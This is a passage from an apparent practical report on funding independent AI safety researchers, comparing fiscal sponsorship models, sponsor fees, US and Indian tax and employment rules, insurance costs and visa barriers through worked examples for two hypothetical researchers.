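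Even when everyone follows the steps, A gets fewer services. A's tax position is the same as with a direct grant, including the uncertainty over self-employment tax. A also buys the insurance, signs the compute contract and is responsible for the debts. The National Network of Fiscal Sponsors' *Guidelines for Pre-Approved Grant Relationship Fiscal Sponsorship* recommends telling a project's vendors, where necessary, that the fiscal sponsor is not responsible for the project's liabilities. The arrangement closely resembles Manifund's agreement with its individual grantees.

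A gains access to donors who can pay only a charity, and has much more freedom than an employee. A would normally keep the copyright and could take other work without asking. Model C may be enough for a researcher who already has health insurance through a spouse and an accountant who understands grants, but it isn't enough for one who wants somebody else to run the payroll.

### Hard cases

The definition does not require a team, but many of the standard documents are written for one. In the Social Impact Commons template for Model A, the charity contracts with a steering committee, and the project director signs in its place only until a committee exists. Other forms suit one person better. Stanford Law School's *Fiscal sponsorship* collection has separate Model A agreements for a committee and for a project manager, and Superbloom will sign with an individual founder.

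The fiscal sponsor's right to give the work to someone else is harder to apply. If A fell ill in the fifth month, Ashgro could in principle hire another researcher to finish, but there may be nobody who could plausibly take over a project built on one person's half-written ideas. Colvin explains that, in that case, the law requires the charity to use the money as closely as possible to the donor's intentions.

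Model C poses its own difficulties for lone researchers. Colvin allows the grantee to be an individual, and Social Impact Commons' *‘Model C’ Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement Template* (2022) is for "a group or individual". But the form in Council on Foundations' *Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement* (2026) offers a choice of corporations, trusts, associations and other entities. Nonprofit Law Blog advises that a grantee should not raise money for itself, and that people connected with it should raise the money as agents of the fiscal sponsor. When the grantee is one person, the grantee and the agent are the same person, so A's funding applications would need careful wording.

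Commercial income complicates Model A sponsorship. Suppose a researcher earns $30,000 by testing an AI company's model. If the testing is part of the sponsored project, the $30,000 belongs to the fiscal sponsor. It may be taxable if the work is unrelated to the sponsor's charitable purposes, and safety testing for a paying client could count as either related or unrelated. The Joint Committee on Taxation notes that a charity can do some unrelated business without endangering its status, but business cannot be its primary activity. Ashgro therefore looks for projects that run primarily on grants and donations.

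A researcher who hopes to turn the project into a start-up has a bigger problem, because the fiscal sponsor may own the code and a charity cannot simply give its property away for private benefit. Model C suits mixed income better, because the testing business stays with A and the grant pays only for the charitable project. According to Nonprofit Law Blog, such grants typically cannot be for general support, so A would have to keep the two sets of costs separate.

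Researcher B lives in Bangalore, so a US sponsor using Model A would have to support B across a border. Ashgro says it can work with projects in most countries, and the coordinator of AI Safety Info, one of its projects, credits Ashgro with helping it "figure out how to pay a global team". A US charity with no Indian entity would still need a lawful way to pay B. It could use an employer of record in India or engage B as a contractor. The second option would be closer to Colvin's Model B, where the project belongs to the fiscal sponsor but an independent contractor carries it out. Both arrangements meet the definition because the charity keeps control of the project and its money.

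In *Fiscal Sponsorship Models and How They Evolved*, Colvin traces Model C to years of negotiation between the United Jewish Appeal's lawyers and the tax authority, and says it has since supported charitable work in almost every country. It is difficult to use in India, however, because a grant from a US fiscal sponsor to B would fall under the same registration rules as a direct grant. Those rules do not cover wages from abroad, so Model A with an employer of record looks more promising for B, subject to Indian legal advice.

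BERI's help for academics usually doesn't meet the definition of fiscal sponsorship. Around the time of its annual report for 2022, BERI invited university research groups and individual academics to apply as new collaborators, and offered those it selected free services, including an Uber account for travel. The university still employs the academic and owns the project. BERI spends charitable money on the work at its own discretion, but it does not take on the project as its own or receive grants on its behalf.

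Researcher A has no university affiliation and would not have qualified under that call. But BERI has since broadened its work, so A could reasonably ask BERI about support.

### Fiscal hosting in the UK

In the UK, fiscal sponsorship is usually called fiscal hosting. A registered charity holds a project's money as restricted funds, and its trustees are responsible for ensuring that the spending serves the charity's purposes. Some organisations outside the UK also call themselves fiscal hosts, including Superbloom and Convergence Analysis, a US charity. The host's country matters for American grants, because a funder that can pay only a US public charity may be unable to pay a British host, or may need extra checks first. Researcher B could therefore move to London and still need a US fiscal sponsor.

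In a funding proposal written after its shared research office in London opened, LISA said it would provide "fiscal sponsorship of new AI safety organisations". For individual researchers, it planned subsidised desks and, if it raised its full $3.74 million budget, about ten one-year fellowships costing around $100,000 each. LISA did not specify a model, fee or starting date for the fiscal sponsorship. AISafety.com's May 2026 list of fiscal sponsors does not include LISA, but the list may be incomplete, so B would have to ask LISA whether it offers the service and whether one person with a grant can use it.

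## What fiscal sponsorship costs and what it saves

Fiscal sponsors usually charge a percentage of the money they handle. On Researcher A's $100,000 grant, published fees range from $5,000 to $14,000 or more. For one person with one grant, the time saved probably isn't worth that much. The better reason to pay is that some funders can give only to a charity.

### Current terms

Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) puts the typical US fee at 5–15% of revenue. The fiscal sponsors that AI safety researchers are most likely to come across mostly charge within that range.

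Ashgro sets its percentage fee based on a project's size, complexity and number of employees. SparkWell's *Fees* lists a 7% charge with a $10,000 minimum, however short the project. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* gives 14% as the usual starting point. Players Philanthropy Fund's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a standard fee of 6%, with possible additional charges, and Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund* also lists a minimum budget. Beacon and the AI Alignment Foundation do not appear to publish their terms.

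| Fiscal sponsor | Fee | Minimum | Fee on A's $100,000 | Speed and notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | 5–10% of project revenue | Not published | $5,000–$10,000 | Not published |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | $100,000 of spending a year | About $6,500 | Answer within two weeks of the introductory call |
| SparkWell | 7% of funds raised | $10,000 fee; six-month stay | $10,000 | Not published |
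| Rethink Priorities | Typically from 14% | Not published | From about $14,000 | Not published |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | 6% of deposits | $30,000 budget a year | $6,000 | First reply in 3–5 business days; either side can leave on 60 days' notice |
| Beacon | Not published | Not published | Unknown | Not published |
| AI Alignment Foundation | Not published | Not published | Unknown | Not published |

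The sponsor with the lowest fee may not be the best deal for A. The Players Philanthropy Fund's directory entry lists bookkeeping and expense processing but not payroll, so A would need to ask whether the 6% fee covers employment. Because SparkWell has a minimum fee, projects raising less than about $143,000 pay more than 7%. SparkWell also expects projects to become independent organisations within 6 to 24 months, which A does not want to do.

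Convergence Analysis charges its fee on spending, so the fee would take about $6,500 of the grant and leave about $93,500 for A to spend. That could put A just below Convergence's $100,000 minimum, unless Convergence counts its fee as spending. A should ask about this on the introductory call.

Rethink Priorities charges a higher fee but helps with more, including recruitment, event planning and work visa applications. But the programme seems to be for organisations. By the end of 2025 it had received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects, which had spent an average of $1.3 million each.

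Apart Research's budget suggests how Ashgro's sliding scale works for a team. Apart, which runs AI safety research events and fellowships, asked donors for $954,800 to cover 12 months, including $47,600 for Ashgro's accounting, legal support and charitable status. That fee is 5.0% of the total, the bottom of Ashgro's range, and about $6,000 for each of Apart's eight full-time positions. A might pay as much as $10,000 for one position, because a small project has less room to bargain and no colleagues to share the cost.

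Fees also depend on whether the fiscal sponsor employs the researcher. Educopia, a US charity outside AI safety, charges projects that joined after June 2026 15% under Model A and 10% under Model C. A researcher who only needs a charity to receive the money should ask for a Model C price.

### Whether it saves A time

Ashgro advertises that fiscal sponsorship saves projects time. For the saving to justify the fee, four things have to be true:

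- Administration takes the researcher many hours.
- The fiscal sponsor can do that work faster.
- The hours saved are worth more than the fee.
- The arrangement adds little paperwork of its own.

The evidence that administration takes many hours comes almost entirely from satisfied clients of fiscal sponsors. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch, credits Rethink Priorities with freeing "hundreds of hours of work". No other published testimonial here comes close to giving a number, and Sevilla was describing an organisation that had just run several hiring rounds, whereas A has nobody to hire. Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organisation Timaeus, praises Ashgro for efficiently handling much of Timaeus's administration, but gives no hours. Sponsors choose which testimonials to publish, and nobody seems to have compared sponsored researchers with similar unsponsored ones.

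As a rough estimate, suppose that A, paid directly, spends two hours a month on bookkeeping and, each year, ten hours on taxes with an accountant's help, ten on finding health insurance and eight on financial reports to the funder. That is 52 hours a year, worth $2,600 at the grant's rate of about $50 an hour for a 2,000-hour year. A 7% fee is $7,000, or 140 hours of A's time. Even if the fiscal sponsor took over all of this work, A would break even on time alone only if the work actually took almost three times as long as estimated.

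| Fee | Cost to A | Break-even at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5,000 | 100 hours |
| 7% | $7,000 | 140 hours |
| 10% | $10,000 | 200 hours |
| 14% | $14,000 | 280 hours |

The result depends on what else A could do with the time. A researcher who could earn $150 an hour would break even on a 7% fee if it saved them about 47 hours. Someone who loses a week of research to the stress of tax forms might also reasonably pay the fee. A team with employees in four countries has far more administration than A does, so Sevilla's "hundreds of hours" could well be accurate for Epoch.

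A fiscal sponsor ought to be faster than A, because its staff file the same kinds of return for many projects, while A would have to learn how for just one. Joining a sponsor is also quicker than founding a charity, and the leader of one SparkWell project says it was running "in a matter of weeks". That advantage matters less to A, who can already receive a grant as an individual.

Fiscal sponsors are also often short of staff. *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (Petkeviciute, Sattely and Squire, 2023) surveyed 100 sponsors. Only 31% thought they had enough staff to support their projects, and most of the others answered "somewhat". Only 30% gave projects direct online access to their accounts, so Ashgro's portal is better than what most sponsors offered at the time.

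Fiscal sponsorship adds paperwork. Raft Foundation, a US fiscal sponsor for community projects, publishes its internal rules. Its *Accountable reimbursements* requires people to submit itemised receipts within 60 days and return any overpayment within 120. Its *Unpayable expenses* rules out reimbursing a Model A project leader who has paid a contractor, because Raft must pay the contractor directly. A leader who urgently needed someone to label data over a weekend therefore couldn't pay them and claim the money back. Social Good Fund's *Project Handbook Change Log* requires a written contract with any contractor who earns $2,000 or more in a year, up from $600 before 2026.

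None of these rules is unreasonable, and a self-employed person has to keep receipts too. If joining takes ten hours and approvals take another hour a month, the arrangement adds 22 hours of work in the first year, which raises the break-even point for a 7% fee to 162 hours. A would still have to write the research reports and find the next grant.

### What A has left

The two arrangements differ in tax as well as in the fee, because employees are taxed differently from self-employed people. The table compares paying A directly as a self-employed person with employing A under Model A at a 7% fee. It uses the same 2026 rates and assumptions as the earlier comparison with a fellowship.

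| | Self-employed | Employee of a fiscal sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Fee | $0 | $7,000 |
| Employer's half of payroll tax | $0 | $6,609 |
| Pay before A's own taxes | $100,000 | $86,391 |
| Self-employment tax, or employee's half of payroll tax | $14,130 | $6,609 |
| Left before income tax and insurance | $85,870 | $79,782 |
| Federal income tax | $8,235 | $10,176 |
| Left after federal tax | $77,635 | $69,606 |

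Before income tax, sponsorship leaves A about $6,100 worse off. This is less than the $7,000 fee because A's wage is smaller, so less payroll tax is due. After income tax, the loss grows to about $8,000 because an employee cannot take the deduction for business income. Before income tax, A would have about $81,500 left at Ashgro's lowest rate and $77,200 at its highest. These figures exclude insurance and smaller state payroll charges.

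Sponsorship compares much worse if A could properly treat a direct grant as a fellowship. A would then keep $86,830 after federal tax, about $17,200 more than as an employee. Employment would give A credit towards Social Security and certainty about the tax, but that is a high price for those benefits. A should therefore settle the tax question with an accountant before signing with a fiscal sponsor.

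Research costs can also make the fee harder to justify. If $20,000 of the grant is for compute, a 7% fee takes $1,400 of it, although paying a cloud bill is little work. A could ask for a lower rate on large purchases that only pass through the sponsor's accounts.

Ideally, the funder covers the fee. Raft Foundation's *Key Information* recommends that projects give the fiscal sponsor's charge its own line in a grant budget, as Apart did. To have $100,000 left after a 7% fee, A would need to request about $107,500. Asking for the extra money is easier before the funder approves the grant.

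### Funders that can pay only a charity

The value of a fiscal sponsor is much clearer when a funder cannot pay A directly. If a donor wanted to give A $100,000 from a donor-advised fund, A would in practice get nothing without a sponsor. With a sponsor that charged a 7% fee, A would be $93,000 better off, even if the sponsor saved A no time.

A large part of Ashgro's business seems to be accepting grants that donors could not make to individuals. Grantable's *Ashgro Inc*, a profile compiled from tax returns, lists 2024 grants of $1,176,285 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and $425,582 from Vanguard Charitable. Both organisations hold donor-advised funds, and their grants equal about 38% of the $4.19 million in contributions that Ashgro reported for that year. These grants are better evidence than the testimonials because they are actual payments, most of which probably could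 not have gone to individuals.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors on which grants to make, also excludes individuals without a fiscal sponsor. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated that one track alone would distribute $10–20 million. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) listed $165,000 for technical research by the Agent Foundations Field Network, with Ashgro as the receiving charity.

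Suppose A pays $7,000 to put the current grant through a fiscal sponsor solely to become eligible for a second grant of $100,000, which would be worth $93,000 after its own fee. A would break even if sponsorship raised the chance of winning the second grant by about 7.5 percentage points. That seems plausible for a strong researcher whose field has several funders offering such grants.

But A may not have to pay the fee on the first grant, because A could take it directly and join a fiscal sponsor only once another funder requires it, provided the sponsor can approve the project in time. A could also reach some of the same donors more cheaply. Lightcone Commons, for example, doesn't take its fee out of the researcher's share.

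Fiscal sponsorship can put some funders off. Zettas, Ely and Andersson (2026) interviewed 68 leaders of fiscal sponsors and sponsored projects for *Considering Barriers to Funding Fiscal Sponsorship*. The leaders described funders who saw sponsored projects as less legitimate, resisted paying the sponsor's costs when they were called fees, or ran into eligibility problems because many projects shared one tax number. The study covers the nonprofit sector generally and relies on fundraisers' accounts of why funders turned them down. AI safety funders already pay Ashgro regularly, so A would probably meet less resistance.

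### Minimum budgets

When a fiscal sponsor charges a percentage fee, a small grant can cost it more to administer than the researcher pays. At 7%, a $20,000 grant brings in $1,400, which covers 28 hours of staff time at $50 an hour. In that time the sponsor has to assess the project, sign a contract, set up its accounts, run payroll and report to the funder. Most of these tasks take about as long for a $20,000 grant as for a $200,000 one. Raft Foundation's *How we work* lists ten steps for a new project, including a meeting, board approval and an onboarding call, and none of them is obviously shorter for a small budget.

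According to Petkeviciute and colleagues, 48% of fiscal sponsors with expenses below $10 million did not recover their full costs. They also report that 78% of all respondents did, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure because these smaller organisations made up two-thirds of the sample. Different sponsors may have answered the two questions. The survey's figures on capacity are clearer. Fiscal sponsors took on 1,944 new projects in a year and turned away 897. When staff can handle only some of the applicants, projects with larger budgets are the obvious choice.

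NOPI, a US fiscal sponsor, asks small projects for at least $100 a month, partly to cover its costs and partly to push them to raise money. It waives the charge for projects that raise more than $12,000 a year. Sponsors may also set minimums at short notice because they are temporarily short of capacity or have changed strategy. Between January 28 and May 31, 2026, Raft reviewed new projects only if their annual budgets were $150,000 or more. A's budget would have been $50,000 too small, and AI safety research did not fit Raft's mission anyway.

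These rules mostly exclude people at the start of their careers. The average Long-Term Future Fund grant was about $43,000, less than half of Convergence's annual minimum. SparkWell would charge such a grantee $10,000, or 23% of the grant. BlueDot Impact's average grant of about $7,200 would not cover SparkWell's fee. Researchers on short grants can have trouble too, because $50,000 for six months may not meet a yearly minimum, even though it is the same rate of spending as A's grant.

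Ashgro, however, publishes no minimum, and Tides, a large US fiscal sponsor, says it works with projects of all sizes. Three researchers with $40,000 each could also apply together to meet Convergence's minimum, if they were really working on one project.

### Ashgro's accounts

Ashgro is the most obvious choice for A, and its tax returns show how quickly it has grown. Siviq, a site that republishes US charities' returns, gives these figures:

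| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0.08 million | $0.01 million |
| 2023 | $2.10 million | $0.53 million |
| 2024 | $4.24 million | $2.67 million |

The latest return Grantable lists is for 2024, so the figures may understate Ashgro's current size. Charity Navigator lists Ashgro's tax number and mission under the name Sangro Inc.

Ashgro's 2024 surplus of $1.57 million is mostly unspent project money rather than profit. Its restricted funds rose from $1.52 million to $2.91 million over the year. The money it can use freely more than doubled, from an audited figure of about $118,000 at the end of 2023 to about $296,000 a year later. The 2024 return appears to show a fall from $1.64 million, but according to a note in the return, that earlier figure predates the audit.

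Ashgro reported management costs of $351,838 in its 2024 return, or 8.3% of revenue. That is within its fee range of 5–10%, which suggests that Ashgro makes little profit from its fees, although the return doesn't list fee income separately. Its unrestricted funds would have covered about ten months of those costs.

Ashgro also has experience paying people abroad. In 2024 it reported just over $1 million of programme spending in Europe, more than a third of its total expenses, but only $12,679 in South Asia, the region that includes India. Researcher B should therefore ask whether Ashgro has ever paid anyone in India and, if so, how.

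## Payroll, contractor status and insurance

A fiscal sponsor that puts a researcher on its staff takes on an employer's duties, including payroll tax, workplace insurance and leave. A charity that pays a contractor or a grantee avoids most of these duties, so the researcher has to buy similar protection or go without. The two sides cannot simply choose the researcher's legal status, because it depends on how they work together in practice.

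### Employee, contractor or grantee

An employee works for a wage under someone else's direction. A contractor runs a business and sells a service to a client. A grantee receives money for a project that serves the funder's charitable purposes, without selling the funder anything. In *Grantees*, Wagner (2022) asked people on research grants how they arranged their finances. One respondent quoted a lawyer's reading of a Long-Term Future Fund agreement, according to which the money had to be spent on the research but was "not dependent on your performance of any services to the granter".

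A researcher can do the same work as a grantee, a contractor or an employee. Suppose Researcher A wants to test whether a method of reading a model's internal states can detect lying. If a charity pays for the project and gets only progress reports in return, A is a grantee. If a company, one of A's several clients, pays a fixed price for A to run the same experiments on its model, A is probably a contractor. If a nonprofit hires A to do the work on its team, A is an employee.

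US law uses several tests to distinguish employees from contractors. For federal employment taxes, the main issue is control. The IRS's *Topic no. 762, Independent contractor vs. employee* sorts the evidence into control over how someone works, control over the financial side of the work, and the relationship between the worker and the business.

Under federal minimum wage, overtime and family leave law, workers are contractors if they are in business for themselves and employees if they depend economically on the payer. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026) sets out this test in a final rule announced on November 19, which doesn't change tax law or state law. Gregston (2026), in *DOL proposes independent contractor rule to replace Biden-era standard*, identifies two core factors in the February proposal for the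 rule: the employer's control and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. A fixed grant offers little opportunity for either profit or loss.

California's test is the hardest for a charity to pass. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions on AB 5* explains that a worker counts as an employee unless the hiring organisation proves three things. Suppose an umbrella nonprofit took on A's project as its own and paid A as a contractor:

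- A must be free from the nonprofit's control. A chooses the experiments, but a typical Model A contract gives the fiscal sponsor full legal control over the project.
- The work must fall outside the nonprofit's usual business. This is difficult to argue if the nonprofit exists to house AI safety projects.
- A must already run an independent business of the same kind. A has one source of income and no other clients, and the agency says that someone who relies on a single employer does not meet this condition.

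A would probably fail the last two conditions, and failing one is enough to make A an employee. Some workers are exempt, including some people who contribute content to academic work or other publications, but the exemptions have further requirements. Exempt workers fall under an older test that weighs many factors, such as whether the work takes special skill, who supplies the equipment and how long the work lasts. A researcher with several paying clients might well qualify as a contractor under that test.

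A genuine grant avoids the problem because the funder is not hiring anyone. But if the funder began assigning A weekly tasks and using the results in its own work, A could start to look like an employee, even if the payment was called a grant.

### Who pays for a wrong label

If California finds that a charity has misclassified an employee as a contractor, the charity may owe restitution and penalties for unpaid minimum wages, overtime, unemployment insurance taxes and workers' compensation cover, according to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency. The charity may also have to pay the employee's share of payroll taxes. Neither a signed contract nor having reported the pay on the tax form for contractors is a defence. The IRS also holds, in *Employee (common-law employee)*, that a label does not determine a worker's status.

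A charity may be tempted to label a researcher a contractor because it costs the charity less. On A's grant with a 7% sponsorship fee, the employer's half of payroll tax was about $6,600. California also charges state payroll taxes on wages but not on contractors' pay, according to its Employment Development Department. But much of the saving comes at A's expense, because a contractor owes self-employment tax and has no employer to provide insurance.

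A payer with a reasonable basis for treating someone as a contractor can sometimes avoid federal employment tax under Section 530, which The Tax Adviser says is often the payer's best defence. Section 530 does not protect against state claims. A dispute could start when, for example, a former contractor applies for unemployment benefit. A Model A fiscal sponsor and its projects are one legal entity, so a large penalty over one project could threaten the others.

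For these reasons, a California fiscal sponsor has little choice but to employ A under Model A. Colvin's Model B, in which a contractor runs the charity's own project, would be risky for a lone researcher in California. If A wants to stay self-employed, Model C or a direct grant fits better.

### Employing someone abroad

A US charity with no office in India cannot easily run an Indian payroll for Researcher B, but an employer of record can, usually through three agreements. The charity signs a service contract with the provider and pays it the salary, the employer's costs and a fee. The provider, or its local company, signs an employment contract with B under Indian law. The charity and B agree separately on the research, confidentiality and ownership of the code, although some providers include these terms in the other two contracts.

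The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on risks from AI, shares staff with two affiliated organisations. One of them, the Future of Life Foundation, told applicants in a 2025 job advertisement, *Nonprofit Operations Manager & 501(c)(4) Specialist*, that the institute would employ anyone in the US and that anyone elsewhere would work for Deel, its employer of record. The job paid $100,000–162,000 plus full benefits. It was a permanent operations post rather than a research grant, but B's arrangement would have the same basic structure.

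An employer of record needs an organisation as its client, so B would still need a fiscal sponsor or another charity to receive the grant. To estimate the cost, suppose that:

- the fiscal sponsor charges 7%;
- the employer of record charges $600 a month, close to what large providers advertised in 2025;
- group health insurance costs $500 a year;
- half of B's salary counts as wages for calculating benefits;
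- the employer puts 12% of those wages into India's provident fund, a compulsory retirement scheme;
- B receives a gratuity, an end-of-service payment, of 15 days' wages for the year.

| Item | Share of B's $100,000 |
|---|---|
| Fiscal sponsor's fee | $7,000 |
| Employer of record's fee | $7,200 |
| Health insurance | $500 |
| Provident fund | $4,721 |
| Gratuity | $1,892 |
| Salary before B's own tax and contributions | $78,687 |

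The two fees total $14,200, while the provident fund and gratuity eventually go to B. As a contractor, B would receive $93,000 but none of the benefits. An employer of record is poor value for small grants because its monthly fee does not depend on the salary. Over a one-year grant of $30,000, the fee would total $7,200, or 24% of the grant.

B may have a stronger reason to use one, since wages may avoid India's restrictions on foreign grants. The foreign money would go to a company as payment for a service. An Indian lawyer should confirm that this works before the charity signs.

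An employer of record also cannot operate everywhere. It needs a company or partner in the worker's country, and US sanctions effectively rule out places such as Iran and North Korea. Some countries restrict the arrangement. Germany, for example, requires a licence to lease out workers and generally limits each assignment to 18 months, which would cover one 12-month grant but not two in a row.

### Five kinds of insurance

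Employment brings some kinds of insurance automatically, but others depend on the fiscal sponsor. The table shows the position in California.

| Insurance | What it covers | Employee under Model A | Contractor or direct grantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Medical care | Included if the fiscal sponsor has a group plan, which small employers need not offer | Needs an individual plan |
| Disability | Part of the income lost to illness or injury | Has the state scheme, through a deduction from wages | Needs a private policy, or can opt into the state scheme |
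| Workers' compensation | Treatment and lost pay after an injury at work | Included, because the employer must provide it | Relies on health and disability cover |
| General liability | Other people's injuries and damaged property | Normally included for work on the project | Needs it mainly for hosting events or renting space |
| Professional liability | A client's losses from mistakes in the work | Included only if the fiscal sponsor has bought it | Needs it for paid testing or advice |

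Disability insurance is easy to forget, but a long illness could cost A far more than a laptop or a lawsuit. Steven Byrnes, a US researcher who lives on grants, told Wagner he pays for his own policy. A new employee may also have a gap in cover. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency says eligibility for the state scheme depends on wages earned as an employee during an earlier "base period". If A had lived on direct grants before joining a fiscal sponsor and fell ill in the second month, A could have no qualifying wages.

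Workers' compensation matters less for desk work than for construction work, but it could still cover a wrist injury from typing or a car crash on a work trip.

The need for liability insurance depends more on the type of project. A researcher who publishes theoretical papers has little use for it, but one who tells a company that its model is safe to release could face a large claim if the test was wrong. Manifund's grant agreement also requires grantees to cover the charity's losses from such claims, which an ordinary policy may exclude. River, a formerly self-employed commenter, pointed out to Wagner that setting up a company protects people from liability for a colleague's mistakes but not for their own.

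### Health insurance for Researcher A

Health insurance is the largest of these costs. Covered California's *Qualified Health Plan 2026 Regional Rates by County* (2025) gives preliminary prices from the state's insurance marketplace. These were the cheapest monthly premiums for a single person in Alameda County, which includes Berkeley:

| Level of cover | Age 25 | Age 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | $405 | $516 |
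| Silver | $510 | $649 |
| Gold | $524 | $667 |
| Platinum | $620 | $789 |

Bronze plans have the lowest premiums but leave patients with the largest bills. At 40, A would pay $7,788 a year ($649 a month) for silver, and gold would cost only $18 a month more. Insurance is expensive in Berkeley. KFF's *Average Monthly Marketplace Premiums by Metal Tier* puts the average cheapest silver plan in California at $522 a month in 2026.

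Prices will rise again in 2027. Covered California (2026) announced a preliminary average increase of 8.4% in Alameda County, which would take A's silver plan to about $704. The national average increase is 13%, according to KFF's *What to Expect During 2027 Open Enrollment*. Anyone can sign up for 2027 coverage until January 31.

From 2021 to 2025, enhanced federal subsidies helped people on middle incomes pay these premiums. Congress let them expire at the end of 2025, and according to KFF's guide, they had not returned by the latest enrolment period. The older, smaller subsidy remains, but it stops completely at an income of 400% of the federal poverty level. For a single person, the cut-off was $62,600 for 2026 cover and is $63,840 for 2027. California's own subsidy is available only up to half that income.

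Covered California's *Many Californians Go Uninsured after Expiration of Federal Enhanced Tax Credits* (2026) reports that 27% of existing customers above the cut-off dropped their cover in 2026, compared with 12% a year earlier. Some of those who dropped it found cover elsewhere.

A has lost less than these figures might suggest. Under the enhanced scheme, people above the cut-off paid no more than 8.5% of their income for a standard silver plan, as CSG Actuarial's *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment* explains. A self-employed person with A's grant has an income of about $93,000 for this purpose, so the limit would have been about $7,900. The standard plan cost a 40-year-old in Berkeley $8,724 in 2026. The subsidy would have been worth about $800, or $1,400 once A deducted the premiums from income. If A were 25, there would have been no subsidy, because the plan cost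 less than the limit at that age.

Researchers on smaller grants have lost more. A 40-year-old in Berkeley with an income of $65,000 would have received about $3,200 under the old rules and now gets nothing. A similar person just below the cut-off still gets about $2,500. Paying into a retirement account can bring someone's income back below the cut-off, which is worth checking before the tax year ends.

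Irregular grants can also leave a researcher having to repay a health insurance subsidy. The marketplace can pay the subsidy in advance, based on expected income, and Gaba (2026), in *Hobbling towards Enrollment*, warns that there is no longer a cap on repayment. A researcher who expects $50,000 and receives a subsidy of about $3,700 would have to repay all of it if a second grant in October took their income above the cut-off. They would do better to ask the funder to pay the second grant in January.

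Joining a fiscal sponsor's group health plan slightly reduces the financial disadvantage of being its employee, because employers can buy health insurance with untaxed money. Without insurance, A had about $8,000 less after federal tax as an employee of a fiscal sponsor than as a self-employed grantee. If A needs a $7,788 plan either way and the fiscal sponsor buys it out of the grant, A still has about $6,700 less as an employee.

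### Between two grants

Suppose a researcher's grant ends in June and the next one starts in October, leaving three months without income. A commenter called MHR told Wagner that US employees have unemployment insurance and contractors normally do not. California pays at most $450 a week, with nothing for the first week, so a researcher who had been an employee there could receive up to about $5,400, which would not cover much more than rent in Berkeley.

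By contrast, a direct grantee with an individual health plan keeps it for as long as they pay the premiums, which come to $1,947 for three months of the silver plan. An employee usually loses the fiscal sponsor's plan soon after the job ends. They can often stay on it by paying the full price, or buy an individual plan outside the normal enrolment period, which Covered California (2026) allows after events such as losing a job. Someone with almost no income may qualify for Medi-Cal, the state's programme for people on low incomes.

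Retirement saving generally stops when the income does. Self-employed grantees can use individual retirement accounts, as Byrnes does, and keep them from one grant to the next. An employee may get retirement contributions from the fiscal sponsor, but some US employers take these back from people who leave within a few years, so A would need to check this before counting them as pay. If A treats a grant as a fellowship to save tax, the grant may not count as earnings for retirement accounts, which would offset part of the tax saving.

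Parental leave is especially hard to fit into a short grant. Federal law gives eligible employees 12 weeks of unpaid leave, but only after 12 months in the job and only at larger employers. A researcher on a 12-month contract would qualify just as the money ran out. California pays employees part of their wages for up to eight weeks of family leave, with eligibility based on past wages. A direct grantee is not entitled to these payments unless they have opted into the state scheme. They can ask the funder for a later end date, but the $100,000 would then have to last 15 months instead of 12.

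Indian law can entitle an employee to 26 weeks of paid maternity leave, and an employer of record would normally pass that cost on to the charity. If B took this leave, it could use half of the year's salary, so the research would need more funding or a smaller plan.

### Families and mid-career moves

Wagner originally asked whether a mid-career person who wants a stable home for a family can live on grants, and suggested that an organisation might offer a kind of tenure to people with independent projects.

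Byrnes was fairly relaxed about the risk. He argued that a successful year is strong evidence that someone can win another grant, and that those who fail can apply for their old kind of job. His own renewals had arrived well before the previous grants ran out. Linch, another commenter, thought this overstated the case for first grants. Funders may back a newcomer with only a 20% chance of being outstanding, to find out whether they are, so winning a first grant is weak evidence that someone will win a second. Linch's point seems especially important for someone leaving a secure job, because they know least about their chances at the first renewal.

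Ulrik Horn, a parent of two, felt a lot of fear when considering a grant but decided it was mostly irrational. Horn often heard from recruiters and was more than 90% confident of finding a full-time job within a week or two. People who are less sure could ask their employer for a sabbatical instead of resigning. This is good advice for people whose skills are in demand, but these comments date from 2022 and early 2023, and the job market may have changed since.

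The usual reply to concerns about costs is that funders can pay more. Ben Williamson had received three grants from the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the Long-Term Future Fund, and found its salaries generous. He guessed that fund managers would happily add 10–20% if it made a grantee more productive. River thought the gap was much larger, and compared a $50,000 salary to a grant of $75,000 or $100,000.

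For a single person in California, Williamson's range is closer. On an $80,000 salary, an employer might pay $6,120 in payroll tax, $7,788 for health insurance and $3,200 towards a pension. Together these add about 21% to the salary, not counting paid leave or unemployment cover. But Williamson was only guessing what funders would do. He was also writing from the UK, where the health service is free to use, and had few responsibilities beyond looking after himself.

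What a family would pay for insurance depends heavily on the other parent's income. A family of four living only on A's grant would be well below the $132,000 subsidy cut-off for its size, and would pay roughly a tenth of its income, or about $9,000 a year, for a standard silver plan. If the other parent earned $45,000 from freelance work, the family would lose the whole subsidy, and insurance for the two adults alone would cost over $17,000 a year. Covered California interviewed a freelance writer with a self-employed husband. The couple's premiums had risen by $2,000 a month in this way, and they insured their son, who has a rare health condition, but went without cover themselves.

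## Visas and the right to work

In 2023, an independent alignment researcher from Canada asked where they could move and stay for several years. They already had funding, but the special US and UK visas open to Canadians required a job. The one exception was a two-year visa for London, which they considered a gamble because they would need a job to stay longer. Nobody replied publicly when they first posted the question. Someone privately suggested trying universities, but the researcher wasn't sure a university would support a visa for a person living on outside grants.

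Researcher B has the same problem and fewer options. Canadian professionals with a US job offer can use a visa that has no annual limit, but Indians have no equivalent.

### Why a grant is not a job

Most work visas depend on an employer. Under the main US rule for temporary workers, which NAFSA's *8 CFR 214.2(h)* reproduces, the employer must file a petition before the worker can apply for a visa. A grant agreement does not provide an employer, so a researcher with only a grant cannot tell an immigration officer who employs them, in what position or at what wage.

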